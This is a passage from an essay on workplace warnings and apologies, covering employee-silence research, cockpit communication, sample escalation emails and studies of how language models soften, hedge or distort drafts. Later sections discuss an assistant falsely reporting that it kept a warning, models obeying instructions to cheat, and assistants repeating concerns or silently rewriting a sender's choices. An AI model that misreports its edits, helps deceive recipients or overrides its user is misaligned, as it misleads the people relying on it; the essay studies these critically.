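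The full version leaves out the request for forgiveness, because Helen has enough to deal with tonight without reassuring the team lead. It explains the command near the end, because she needs the list of invoices first. It also promises a restore by 9 and a new approval rule, but an assistant can't know that either is true. The team lead has to confirm both with the people responsible, because a second broken promise would undo much of the apology.

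If counsel rules out any admission, the team lead can replace the opening paragraph and cut the explanation:

> Your "Invoices 2026" folder and its 2,300 invoices have been missing from our live server since 4.10 this afternoon. I'm sorry for the extra work this gives you while you're closing October's books. I can't discuss the cause yet, but you don't need to look for one on your side.

The paragraph about the backup can stay if counsel agrees to the offer of free help. This is only a partial apology, and Helen may well resent it. But every sentence is true, she can see that the team lead is holding something back, and she can do everything tonight that the full version would have allowed. If counsel also wants to remove the mention of the 64 lost invoices, the team lead should explain to counsel that Helen would then wait for a restore that can't bring them back, and ask how else they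 can tell her in time.

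## Escalations and warnings to superiors

A team lead who apologises to Helen may lose her business, whereas an engineer who warns a director about a failed restore test may lose standing with someone who can influence their pay and promotion. Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness predicts that the engineer will soften the warning. Studies of offices and cockpits suggest that people do soften such warnings, and that many say nothing.

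### Why employees keep quiet

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports interviews with 40 full-time employees in industries such as consulting and finance. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. All 40 were part-time MBA students who volunteered, so the percentage may not hold for other workers.

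The most common fear, mentioned by 30%, was being labeled a "troublemaker" or "complainer". 27.5% worried about damaging relationships they relied on, 25% thought speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5% feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion. People could give several reasons, and about a third also mentioned their own inexperience or low rank.

Milliken and colleagues suggest that a label such as "troublemaker" does harm by spreading. Coworkers who hear it trust the person less and leave them out of discussions, which makes it hard for them to do their job. The researchers call this part of their account speculative, but it would explain why people fear a label, which they can't appeal, as much as a formal penalty such as dismissal.

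NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a later laboratory experiment and two surveys by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, in which feeling powerless played a key part in employees' silence. IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* reports that the effect was weaker when employees thought their supervisor was open to input. A director who asks, "What could stop this launch?" may therefore do more to encourage candor than any improvement to the engineer's draft.

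### Soft warnings in the cockpit

Cockpit recordings show most closely how people warn a superior, because they preserve the exact words. *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents* (Goguen, Linde and Murphy, 1986) divided the transcripts of eight airline accidents into 1,725 remarks and scored how "mitigated", or softened, each one was. On their scale, "Close the window" is direct, "Would you close the window?" is slightly mitigated, and "Please, would you mind closing the window?" is highly mitigated. Six airline crew members who scored a sample agreed with the researchers about 80% of the time.

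Crew members softened their requests more when they spoke to a superior, and became more direct once the whole crew had recognised a problem or an emergency. The engineer is writing the restore warning before the director knows there is a problem, which is when people soften most.

New topics that nobody took up were also more mitigated, or softened, on average than those that got a response. The same was true of proposals that the captain didn't approve, although there were only 62 proposals. In a further 1988 paper on politeness and aviation accidents, Linde found that captains were less likely to act on a first officer's suggestion when it was indirect, according to Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*.

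This doesn't prove that soft wording made the suggestions fail. An unsure first officer may speak tentatively, and the captain may reject the suggestion because it is a poor one. The researchers didn't code whether each suggestion was right. They also treated the remarks as separate observations although only 25 people made them, so their statistical tests probably make the results look more certain than they are.

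Fischer and Judith Orasanu, a NASA researcher, made a fairer comparison by giving 157 US airline pilots the same eight written incidents. Captains read that a first officer had made an error, and first officers read that a captain had. In one incident, the other pilot was flying towards heavy rain 25 miles ahead. Participants wrote down exactly what they would say.

Captains mostly gave commands, such as "Turn 30° right." First officers mostly hinted, for example with "That return at 25 miles looks mean" (a return is a radar echo). When the risk was higher, first officers made 47% of their requests directly, up from 24%, but hints remained their most common choice. In the high-risk incidents, they were more indirect about a captain's embarrassing mistakes than about minor ones. In a parallel study of 376 European pilots, the gap between the ranks was smaller, and one group of first officers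 switched mainly to commands when the risk was high. Deference therefore seems to depend partly on local habits, which training might change.

In a follow-up, 63 pilots imagined that they had made the mistake themselves and rated how well different wordings would get them to act. Both ranks preferred statements of shared duty, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now", to commands, even when the risk was high. Requests with a reason also scored higher than those without one, though the pilots found them no more direct.

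Captains also rated hints highly, which is good evidence against always being blunt. But the pilots already knew about the mistake when they read the hint, and the ratings reflected a good atmosphere as well as a solution. Many of the first officers' hints also stated hard facts, such as "I show you 15 kts slow," from which a captain would know he had to speed up. A vague hint, such as telling a director that a restore test "had some issues," may leave the director with no idea what to do.

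### What an accident record can prove

On 13 January 1982, Air Florida Flight 90 took off from Washington in heavy snow with ice on its wings. Ice had probably also blocked the engine sensors, and the instruments showed more power than the engines were producing. During the takeoff run the first officer said, "That don't seem right, does it?", according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 737-200*. He objected again, and the captain answered, "Yes it is, there is eighty," referring to their speed in knots. The first officer disagreed once more, then said "maybe it is," and then said he didn't know. The aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, and 78 people died.

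The first officer's opening question invited reassurance, and the captain gave it. At no point did the first officer propose stopping.

In its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1982), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the first officer had "clearly expressed" his doubt and that the captain's failure to stop the takeoff was a direct cause of the crash. The NTSB also wrote that the first officer's comments "were not assertive" and that a firmer statement might have prompted the captain to act. Both findings can be true, since a person can express doubt clearly without saying what should be done about it.

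It would be wrong to say that polite wording caused the crash. The recording shows what the two men said and how much time they had, but not what the captain understood or whether "Stop the takeoff" would have changed his mind. The investigators also blamed the crew for leaving the engine anti-ice system off and for taking off with snow or ice on the wings.

Studying only accidents also leaves out the flights on which a soft warning worked. Even in accidents, silence is rarely the whole explanation. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analyses 14,128 coded turns of conversation from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, somebody voiced a safety concern in all but two of the accidents, and others' responses varied. *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie,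 2025) analyses 45 flight-deck transcripts and concludes that crews build a more accurate shared understanding of a danger when they engage with a warning.

The engineer can't make the director listen, but can ask for a decision in a way that is hard to answer with "thanks, noted", and can plan what to do if the director doesn't answer.

### Training and structure

In 1979, before the Air Florida crash, the NTSB recommended assertiveness training for crew members below the captain. One technique that came into use is graded assertiveness, in which a junior person makes increasingly firm statements until someone acts. A common version is PACE, which stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency.

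| Step | What the engineer might say |
|---|---|
| Probe | "Have you seen the results of the restore test?" |
| Alert | "The restore failed. If the database goes down after launch, we could lose customers' data." |
| Challenge | "I think we need to postpone the launch. Can you decide by noon on Thursday?" |
| Emergency | "We have to stop moving customers' data now." |

The ladder gives a junior person steps between hinting and confrontation, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Goguen and colleagues pointed out that researchers can't use accident transcripts to test whether more direct language improves a crew's performance, and proposed simulator experiments. Fischer and Orasanu suggested that training should include planned follow-ups for when a hint fails. A first officer can go through every step in seconds, but each step may take a day by email, so the engineer's first email should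 include the challenge.

Hospitals have relied more on a fixed structure called SBAR, which stands for situation (what is happening), background (what led to it), assessment (what the speaker thinks is wrong) and recommendation (what they want the listener to do). Because SBAR includes an opinion and a request, a junior nurse may feel less presumptuous about giving them.

*Structured patient handover in high-risk areas*, a German review, describes a comparison of two hospitals. The rate of reported communication errors was 11% at the one that introduced SBAR and 31% at the other. The SBAR hospital also trained whole teams, handed out pocket cards and put up posters, so SBAR itself may not explain the whole difference. The review also reports 23% fewer medical errors and 30% fewer preventable harmful events after hospitals introduced I-PASS, an alternative scheme that came with its own package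 of measures. But *The use of Introduction, Situation, Background, Assessment, and Recommendation handover* (Lazzari and Rabottini, 2025), an analysis of 29 studies, noted at the start that the benefits remained uncertain. Most of this research also concerns staff handing over patients, which is less daunting than telling a boss to stop something.

### The parts of a usable escalation

An escalation should state the problem, the evidence for it, the consequence of doing nothing, the decision the sender needs and the deadline for making it. SBAR covers most of this but has no separate place for a deadline. A deadline matters more in an email than at a bedside because the reader may not open the email until the next day.

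People who soften a warning usually still mention the problem, but more vaguely, so "the restore failed" becomes "we saw some unexpected results". They are more likely to leave out the decision they need, because asking a director to postpone a launch can feel like giving an order. They also understate the severity, so "we could lose customers' data" becomes "there may be some impact", and they blur the deadline, so "by noon on Thursday" becomes "when you get a chance". The cockpit studies support the claim about requests, since first officers often described a problem and left the captain to work out what to do. The claims about severity and deadlines are only inferences, though a date puts pressure on the reader and polite wording tends to reduce pressure.

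An engineer may also leave out the test results to keep the email short and friendly. Without them, the director has only the engineer's word, which carries little weight if the engineer is junior.

### The risk to the sender

Some employees have good reason to be afraid to speak up. One man whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed had raised a concern about company policies and was told that he should shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. He dropped the matter because he couldn't risk losing his job. The study doesn't show how often this happens, so nobody should promise an engineer that a respectful tone will protect them.

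The engineer can still reduce the risk without weakening the warning. The suggestions below rest more on judgment than on experiments.

It usually makes sense to tell the immediate manager first. A fifth of the interviewees worried about harming someone else by speaking up, and one feared that going over her boss's head would put him in a bad position. A quick call to the director before the email also helps, because the director can hear the news privately and ask questions. The managers Jackall studied used informal talk in much the same way, but here an email should follow so that the warning doesn't get lost. If the manager doesn't act on the problem, the engineer may need to go to the security or compliance team instead.

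The engineer should send the warning as soon as the result is solid, even if nobody knows the cause. Waiting for a full explanation leaves the director less time to act and can make it look as though the engineer hid the problem.

The message should be factual and describe the system rather than anyone's character. "Both restore attempts failed" gives the director something to act on, while "nobody here takes backups seriously" starts an argument about blame. Naming a colleague who checked the result can also help, because the director will find it harder to dismiss the warning as one person's complaint. Of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the issue and were also uneasy about raising it, so the engineer may not be alone.

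A dated email also protects the engineer if someone later asks why nobody gave a warning. But a message that reads like evidence for a future dispute will make the director defensive, so the engineer should leave out phrases like "as I have repeatedly said". The engineer should keep the record on company systems, because forwarding confidential data to a private account could be a disciplinary offence. Anyone who expects retaliation should talk to a union, a lawyer or a whistleblowing service before sending anything, because legal protection depends on the country and the subject of the warning.

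### The restore warning in two drafts

The restore test fails on Tuesday 10 November, a week before launch. The engineer asks an assistant to make the warning to Ruth, the director, "less alarming", and gets this:

> Hi Ruth,
>
> Hope the launch preparations are going well! The team has made great progress on backups. We did see a few unexpected results in a recent restore test, so we might want to take another look at that area at some point. I'm sure it's nothing to worry about, but I'm happy to chat if useful.

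A clear and respectful version would be:

> Subject: Decision on launch date needed by noon on Thursday after failed restore test
>
> Hi Ruth,
>
> We can't reliably restore data from our backups, and I think we need to postpone the launch on 17 November until we can. Could you decide by noon on Thursday, before we start moving customers' data to the new system on Friday?
>
> This morning Leila and I tried twice to restore last night's backup. Both times, about a third of the test records came back unreadable. I've attached the log. We don't know the cause yet. If we launch and the main database fails, we could lose customers' data for good.
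>
> Leila's team is working on a fix and expects to finish a full retest by the 20th. Keeping the current date would mean launching without a working backup. Please tell Jon and me which you choose.
>
> I know a delay this late is costly. Jon has seen the results, and I can call you at 4 today to go through them.

| Part | Hinting email | Clear email |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | "A few unexpected results" | The team can't reliably restore data |
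| Evidence | None | Two attempts, a third of the records unreadable, and the log |
| Consequence | "Nothing to worry about" | Customers could lose data for good |
| Decision | "Might want to take another look" | Postpone, or launch without a working backup |
| Deadline | "At some point" | Noon on Thursday, before the data move |

The worst sentence in the hinting email is "I'm sure it's nothing to worry about", because the engineer doesn't believe it. Ruth could quote it later to show that the engineer had told her the launch was safe.

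The clear email is still tactful. With "I think we need to", the engineer appeals to a shared duty, as in the wording pilots preferred over commands. The engineer also acknowledges the downsides of a delay and leaves the decision to Ruth. "We don't know the cause yet" describes a real gap in the team's knowledge, so Ruth is less likely to take it for politeness. The engineer mentions Jon, the engineer's manager, so that Ruth knows nobody has gone behind his back.

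If the engineer is nervous about seeming to lecture a director, they could add "You may already have a plan for this." That protects Ruth's image and does no harm as long as the request and the deadline stay in the message.

If Ruth hasn't replied by Wednesday afternoon, the engineer should call her, and then ask Jon to reach her or someone else who can stop Friday's data move. If she chooses to launch, the engineer should ask Jon whether anyone else has to approve it, since customers would bear much of the risk.

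## What language models do to a blunt draft

The evasive emails to Tom, Helen and Ruth are fictional, so they don't show how real assistants behave. Researchers have tested how language models rewrite angry comments, student essays, scientific findings and medical notes, and one recent experiment used emails to a boss. The models often changed how strongly the writer had put something. It is much less clear whether a recipient would still get the facts from the rewrite.

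### How much anger survives polishing

Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, measured what a reader can still tell about the sender after a model has polished a message. They describe polishing as a channel. A sender in some state s, such as a degree of hostility, writes a message m. A model, the polisher, rewrites it as Π(m), and a reader ρ estimates s from the text. For the true value of s they took the ratings that people had given the original message. The share of the signal that survives is the retention:

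Retention = corr(ρ(Π(m)), s) / corr(ρ(m), s)

Here corr is a correlation, which is 1 when the reader ranks messages in the same order as the human ratings and about 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. Retention of 100% means the reader ranks the polished messages as accurately as the originals.

Chen and Chen instructed four language models to polish tweets, online comments, written requests and reactions to news stories while keeping the meaning. The readers were also models, which they had trained to predict human ratings. On the original comments, the reader's estimates of toxicity (how hostile or abusive a comment is) had a correlation of 0.830 with the human ratings. After Llama-3.1-8B polished the comments, the correlation was 0.345, or 42% of the original value.

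For every ten percent of a message's tokens (words or parts of words) that a polisher changed, the reader lost 9.7 percentage points of the toxicity signal and 7.8 of the politeness signal. Topic, sentiment, irony and empathy lost less than one point each. The polishers were removing the words that carry anger. Llama-3.1-8B deleted profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it, and intensifiers from 65%. Rewording alone doesn't explain the loss, because translating the comments into German and back changed 21% of the tokens but kept 92% of the toxicity signal.

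Most of the loss came from the most toxic fifth of comments. The reader's estimates fell by 1.88 standard deviations for these comments, compared with 0.16 for the least toxic fifth, so a furious complaint and a mild one ended up looking much alike.

A reader might learn to adjust for this if polishing made every message milder by the same amount, but not if it turned different messages into nearly the same text. To find out which was happening, Chen and Chen retrained the reader on polished comments. Its correlation rose from 0.345 to 0.533, which closed 39% of the gap to 0.830. For politeness, retraining closed 54% of the gap. They also told a general-purpose language model that an AI had polished the comments and asked it to judge what the original writer felt. This closed only 6% of that model's own gap on toxicity.

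A better reader might recover some of the other 61% of the toxicity gap. Tom also knows his manager, which none of these readers did. But the result makes it doubtful that he could tell how worried the manager was just from knowing that an assistant had polished the email.

The wording of the request made a large difference. This table compares the polisher that preserved the most signal with the one that preserved the least:

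| Request | Qwen3-14B: tokens changed | Toxicity signal kept | Politeness signal kept | Llama-3.1-8B: tokens changed | Toxicity signal kept | Politeness signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix only the grammar | 3% | 100% | 99% | 6% | 98% | 99% |
| Polish | 10% | 94% | 97% | 36% | 42% | 67% |
| Polish but keep the exact tone | 2% | 100% | 99% | 37% | 64% | 74% |
| Make it more professional | 29% | 60% | 81% | 63% | 28% | 42% |

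Asking Qwen3-14B to keep the tone worked, but mainly because the model then changed almost nothing. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote as much as before but kept somewhat more of the signal. Asking for a "more professional" draft did the most damage with both models, which is a concern because office workers are quite likely to ask for that.

These percentages are a poor guide to the assistants most offices use, such as ChatGPT or Claude, because all four polishers are small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they differed greatly from each other. Also, no person read the polished messages.

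Removing anger is also different from removing facts. If a manager calls Tom's work "a disgrace", an assistant should take that out. But anger may be the draft's only sign of how serious the problem is. Tom can tell from "I am sick of these deadlines" that something is badly wrong, but not from "I'd like to discuss our deadlines". Adding the missing sentence about his job is better than keeping the anger, which would still leave him guessing.

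Some evidence from human readers suggests that harshness doesn't achieve much. Hagedorn and Klinger (2026), in *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone*, showed 408 people messages from an imaginary negotiation over a bicycle repair. The writers had revised some of the messages after an assistant advised a friendlier or more assertive tone. Recipients thought better of senders who had made their messages friendlier. They were no more willing to concede after messages revised to sound more assertive, but were more willing after messages they found less negative. Nobody had real money at stake, so an actual repair shop might respond differently.

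### Why people prefer the model's version

Zhao and Hawkins had models write feedback from scratch instead of polishing a person's draft. They used Yoon and colleagues' scenarios about poems and presentations, and compared the models' feedback with feedback written by people. Evaluators preferred the model's version in 66% of trials, and in 72% of trials where the speaker's goal was to be informative.

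Yet the models hedged more than people did, even about good performances, where people mostly didn't hedge. In a multiple-choice version, people who had to be informative about a poor performance often chose "it was bad", while models sometimes chose softer wording. The open-ended replies came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024, so newer models may hedge less. The models also differed from one another, and with no goal specified, GPT-4o gave almost the same multiple-choice answers as when it was told to be informative.

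The 66% doesn't show that the models' feedback was clearer, because the evaluators already knew from the scenario what the speaker really thought and didn't have to work it out from the reply. A manager who checks a draft to Tom is in the same position. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that some evaluators picked whichever reply sounded nicer, and they call for tests of what listeners learn from such replies.

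Language models also tend to make the tone of workplace writing more pleasant. Nguyen and colleagues found that AI rewrites made the emails in their game more formal and more empathetic.

### Edits that change the claim

A rewrite can also change the writer's claim. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who had the model write much of the text than among people without access to it. The comparison isn't fully randomized, because participants chose how heavily to use the model, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. People who used it only for information or advice wrote essays similar to those of the group without it.

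In a separate test, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised 86 essays that students wrote in 2021 about self-driving cars. Even when told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar, the models changed the essays more than the students had in their own revisions. Their edits also shifted the essays in a common direction, which on this topic was towards supporting self-driving cars rather than towards neutrality.

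Abdulhai and colleagues measured these movements with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. Embeddings also pick up style, so distance alone doesn't prove that the meaning changed. A more convincing example is a student's claim that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", which Claude Haiku changed to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" in what was supposed to be a grammar edit. The edit reversed the student's reason and dropped "perhaps" from the conclusion. The models had an expert's comments on each essay, which might explain some of the changes, but they added even more emotional language without the comments.

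Language models sometimes strengthen claims when they rewrite them. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. The paraphrases changed how certain the claim sounded in 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model, and in 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. In one case, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as a possible explanation, and the model rewrote it as the definite one.

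Bigger models had the same problem. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed the certainty in 46% to 70% of scientific findings when rewriting them as news. Adding an instruction to preserve certainty, along with two other cautions, only reduced the average rate for scientific paraphrases from 51% to 40%.

These rates are based on another model's judgments and include slight changes, and human annotators agreed only weakly about which sentences sounded more certain. In whole documents, the models changed far fewer claims, with rates of 15% to 25% in academic abstracts and 2% to 5% in radiology reports. But if the engineer writes that a faulty disk may have caused the failed restore and the assistant drops "may", that one change could lead Leila's team to spend two days replacing the wrong part.

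How much a language model weakens a blunt draft depends largely on what the user asks for, even with recent models. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), Liao, Huang and colleagues gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When asked only to polish a paragraph, none of the models added doubts or limits that the paragraph didn't support. When asked to make it hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the paragraphs' claims and retracted 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted 0.4%.

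Some of that caution was justified. Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers. The prompt for these rewrites had mentioned a reviewer's likely concerns. Of the 18 changes that both students called retractions, they agreed that 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary. But most of the added qualifications they checked were already clear to a careful reader. Four other students who read the rewrites thought the authors sounded less certain, though they still answered every comprehension question correctly.

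In an office version of the peer-review request, an engineer might ask an assistant to "make sure nobody can pick holes in this". The assistant could respond by hedging a test result that the engineer has already confirmed twice. More usefully, it could catch a claim that the engineer can't support.

Asking a model whether a rewrite kept the meaning isn't a reliable safeguard. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change in meaning, such as "often" becoming "always", in each of 80 passages and asked four models whether the meaning was the same. When the rest of the passage was untouched, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73. When another model had reworded the surrounding sentences, it approved 60 of 77, although the altered sentence was identical. A short checklist covering points such as frequency, possibility and scope brought this down to 1 of 78. The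 other three models also approved more altered passages after the rewording and fewer with the checklist. Because Kaliutau planted the changes, the results don't show how often assistants introduce such changes themselves.

### Which parts of the core content are at risk

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), by Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, comes closest to a test on difficult workplace messages. In this experiment, 175 employed adults in Japan and the US wrote to a supervisor to ask a favour, disagree or refuse a task. Each wrote one email unaided and two with AI drafts they could edit, one draft direct and the other indirect. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the assisted emails came from the draft. With the indirect draft, Americans used 4.9 more markers of politeness and indirectness per 100 words than they did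 unaided.

An assistant's draft may weaken the action a message requests. One American who disagreed with a new way of collecting data wrote unaided that the team should "revert changes". Another, using the indirect draft, asked, "would it be possible to reconsider the timing and procedure of the change?" A supervisor could satisfy the second request without changing anything. These were different people, so the comparison doesn't prove that the assistant weakened anyone's request. A Japanese participant with the direct draft proposed two specific options, which suggests that an assistant can also make a request clearer. The researchers chose the drafts for their strong contrast in style, so everyday drafts may have less effect.

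There is little evidence on whether facts survive polishing. Messages kept their topic in Chen and Chen's study, but it used only six broad categories, so a message about a deadline could lose the date and still count as the same topic. In the email experiment, one draft of a leave request asked for Wednesday to Friday, while the other draft of the same request asked for Thursday evening to Sunday. Sakai and colleagues counted markers of style, which wouldn't show whether participants noticed the difference.

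When a language model removes personal wording, it could also hide who is responsible. In the essays that Abdulhai and colleagues studied, even minimal edits reduced pronouns by 31% to 56%, and a sentence without "we" or "you" may no longer identify who did something. Llama-3.1-8B removed first-person pronouns from only 5% of the messages that contained them, but it did turn "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which removed the person along with the insult. A model could turn "We deleted your invoices" into "an incident occurred" in the same way, though none of these studies measured how often that happens.

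Severity is the part of a blunt message with the most evidence of being weakened in a rewrite, because readers use both anger and certainty to judge how serious something is. That evidence is indirect, since nobody asked the readers how serious they thought the problem was. There is no direct evidence about consequences or deadlines, because none of these experiments tested whether "you could lose your job" or "by noon on Thursday" survives a request for a gentler email.

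Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving a model a blunt email with known core content, asking it to soften the wording, and then asking recipients what happened, how serious it is and what they have to do by when. *Stance Drift* (2026) uses a similar design for opinions. One model writes an argument for a given position, and the recipient uses a model to identify that position. In its example, a sender who agreed that people should abandon AI came across as disagreeing. A workplace test should also include a model on the recipient's side, because a director as busy as Ruth may read only an AI summary of the engineer's email.

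## What the assistant owes the sender and the recipient

Suppose an assistant drops the job warning from the manager's email, the manager sends it, and Tom misses his next deadline without knowing that his job was at risk. The email went out under the manager's name, but the assistant chose most of the words. This is probably common, since the AI draft also supplied most of the words in the assisted emails that Sakai and colleagues studied.

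### Whose words they are

When an assistant revises a manager's email, its reply often includes both statements to the manager and a draft of the email. "I've softened the opening and kept your warning about his job" is the assistant's own statement, while everything after "Hi Tom" is a draft that the manager can use, change or discard. If the assistant has deleted the warning, its statement is false and it has misled the manager it is working for, regardless of the email's quality.

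In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman divided the speaker into three roles: the animator, who utters the words; the author, who selects them; and the principal, whose position they express. Someone who writes their own email fills all three. A manager who uses an assistant is still the principal, so the recipient will hold the manager to what the email says, but the assistant has taken over much of the author's role.

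On this account, an assistant that drafts a misleading email isn't lying, because it asserts nothing to Tom, but it may still be helping someone else mislead him. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree, which depends on how bad the wrong is, what the helper knew, how much the help mattered, and how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. If the manager writes "make this gentler" and the assistant drops the warning, the assistant has done its job badly, but nobody set out to deceive Tom. An assistant that complies with "word it so he doesn't realise how serious this is" is knowingly helping the manager deceive him.

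People can hold the developer to the same standard, because the developer decides how the assistant will respond to such requests. This is true even if a language model can't know or intend anything in the sense that blame requires, which is an open question.

Ghostwriters faced a version of this problem long before AI assistants did. Most voters know that politicians have speechwriters, so a ghostwritten speech deceives few of them about who wrote it. Medical ghostwriting is more troubling. A drug company pays a writer to draft a paper, a professor signs it, and doctors wrongly trust that it is independent. The difference is whether readers rely on a false belief. Tom has little reason to care who chose the words in his manager's email, but he relies on what it tells him about his job. Helen may care a little more who wrote "I'm sorry", though she needs the list of invoices first. So it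 seems fair that whoever signs an email must answer for it, though that doesn't excuse a ghostwriter who knew it would mislead.

### Leaving responsibility with the sender

One view is that the sender alone is responsible and the assistant should write what they ask for. The sender usually knows far more than the assistant, which has only a few lines of text. The manager, for example, knows whether Tom heard the warning in person this morning and what human resources advised. Having one person clearly accountable also helps Tom, because he can take a complaint to his manager without being told that the software chose the wording. Finally, a few companies make the assistants that many people use, so a company's rule about what its assistant will write comes close to a rule about what people may say to their colleagues.

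These are good reasons to hold the sender responsible, but others can be responsible too. A robber and a getaway driver are both guilty, and neither is less guilty because of the other. The view also depends on the sender having chosen what the email says, which is doubtful when the manager asked for a polite draft and didn't notice that the warning was missing.

It also assumes that senders will feel the responsibility it gives them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) casts some doubt on that. The paper reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them. About 75% of those who had to write explicit rules for the machine stayed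 honest, compared with only 12% to 16% of those who could set a general goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, without telling the machine to lie.

In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, either to another person or to a language model. They didn't consistently ask for more cheating from models than from people. But fewer than half of the human agents carried out an instruction to cheat as much as possible, whereas the models usually did. Forbidding the specific kind of cheating made the models follow such instructions less often but usually didn't stop them altogether. The experiments used models such as GPT-4o, so newer models may refuse more often.

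Asking an assistant to "make it sound diplomatic" is somewhat like using the goal scale. The manager names a result and leaves the assistant to find the words, so they never have to type a misleading sentence. But a manager sees the draft before sending it, signs it, and will meet Tom again, all of which should restrain them. The study's participants were cheating on a die roll for money, with no colleague receiving a message. The ordinary-language experiments, which most resemble a chat with an assistant, found no consistent rise in requests to cheat. The study therefore gives a reason to worry about vague requests and obedient models, but its percentages don't show how often an office worker will use an assistant to hide bad news.

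### Duties to the recipient

A second view is that the assistant also has duties to the recipient. Tom has no say in the conversation that produces the email, and he may lose his job because of what it leaves out. A professional writer in the assistant's position would hesitate to hide that risk from him. The assistant also writes for many senders, so if it habitually turned warnings into pleasantries, readers would learn to distrust all polite email, much as the inflated references Bok describes make honest praise worth less.

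This view is modest if it only requires the assistant not to help deceive Tom, but far more demanding if the assistant must make sure he knows about the risk to his job. The assistant is badly placed to carry out that larger duty. It can't tell whether the manager has already spoken to Tom, and in Helen's case it might insist on including a fact that a lawyer has good reason to hold back. Senders who suspected that their assistant was working for the other side would also tell it less, which would probably make the draft worse for the recipient too.

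The case for protecting the recipient looks strongest with the restore warning, since customers could lose their data. But the engineer is frightened of the director, and fear already keeps many employees quiet. If the assistant will only write a full warning, the engineer may send nothing. With a weak email, Ruth could at least ask a question.

### Frank advice, then deference

The most defensible view is that the assistant should tell the sender frankly what a draft would do and then respect their decision, except where the result would be serious deception or harm. Lawyers have worked under a similar arrangement for decades. Under the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, a lawyer must give candid advice, and the client decides what to aim for. The lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer facts to the other side, but may not knowingly make a false statement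 of material fact to them or help the client commit fraud. According to the commentary, a partly true but misleading statement can count as a misrepresentation. The comparison isn't exact, because a lawyer has training, a licence that can be revoked and a client they can question at length, but it shows that someone can write loyally on another person's behalf and still have limits.

For an assistant, deception is serious when the sender knows that the draft will give someone a false belief and that person, or a third party, could lose something important as a result. The three cases test each view when the sender asks for evasion outright:

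| Request | The sender alone is responsible | The assistant also has duties to the recipient | The assistant advises, then defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager: "Word it so Tom doesn't realise how serious this is" | Writes it | Refuses unless the email mentions the risk to his job | Offers a clear version; will leave the subject for a meeting, but won't write anything that makes Tom feel safe |
| Team lead: "Don't tell Helen that 64 invoices are gone for good" | Writes it | Refuses unless the email lists them | Explains that she could rebuild them tonight; will leave out the cause, but won't imply that everything is coming back |
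| Engineer: "Tell Ruth it's nothing to worry about" | Writes it | Refuses unless the email asks for a decision by a deadline | Offers a polite version with the facts; accepts gentler wording, but not reassurance that the engineer knows is false |

The last column allows a message to leave things out but not to give false reassurance. A manager often has legitimate reasons not to discuss someone's future by email. A short message about Tuesday's meeting doesn't deceive Tom about his job, but an email written to convince him that all is well does.

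This view has weaknesses. A manager can claim to have warned Tom when they haven't, and the assistant can't check. Assistants will differ on what counts as "serious." Senders can also ignore the advice. But an assistant that explains the problem will at least help senders who didn't mean to be evasive, and research on feedback suggests there are many of them and that a simple warning can be enough.

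### The charge of paternalism

Commenting on a draft isn't paternalistic, though some users will object that they asked for an email and got a lecture. Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good. If the assistant tells the manager that the draft no longer mentions Tom's job, the manager can still send it unchanged. Refusing to write false reassurance for Tom isn't paternalistic either. It limits what the manager can get from the assistant, but for Tom's sake, just as a rule against forging a colleague's signature protects the colleague.

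The manager who hides the warning because Tom would be crushed may be the one being paternalistic. Tom would probably resent being misled because of a guess, as Lupoli and colleagues' participants did.

The charge is partly fair, though, because an assistant can be overbearing without refusing anything. It might repeat its concern after the manager has answered it, or demand reasons before correcting punctuation. Putting the warning back in without telling the manager would be worse, because the manager might unknowingly send a threat of dismissal that they had decided to deliver in person.

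### OpenAI's rules for its models

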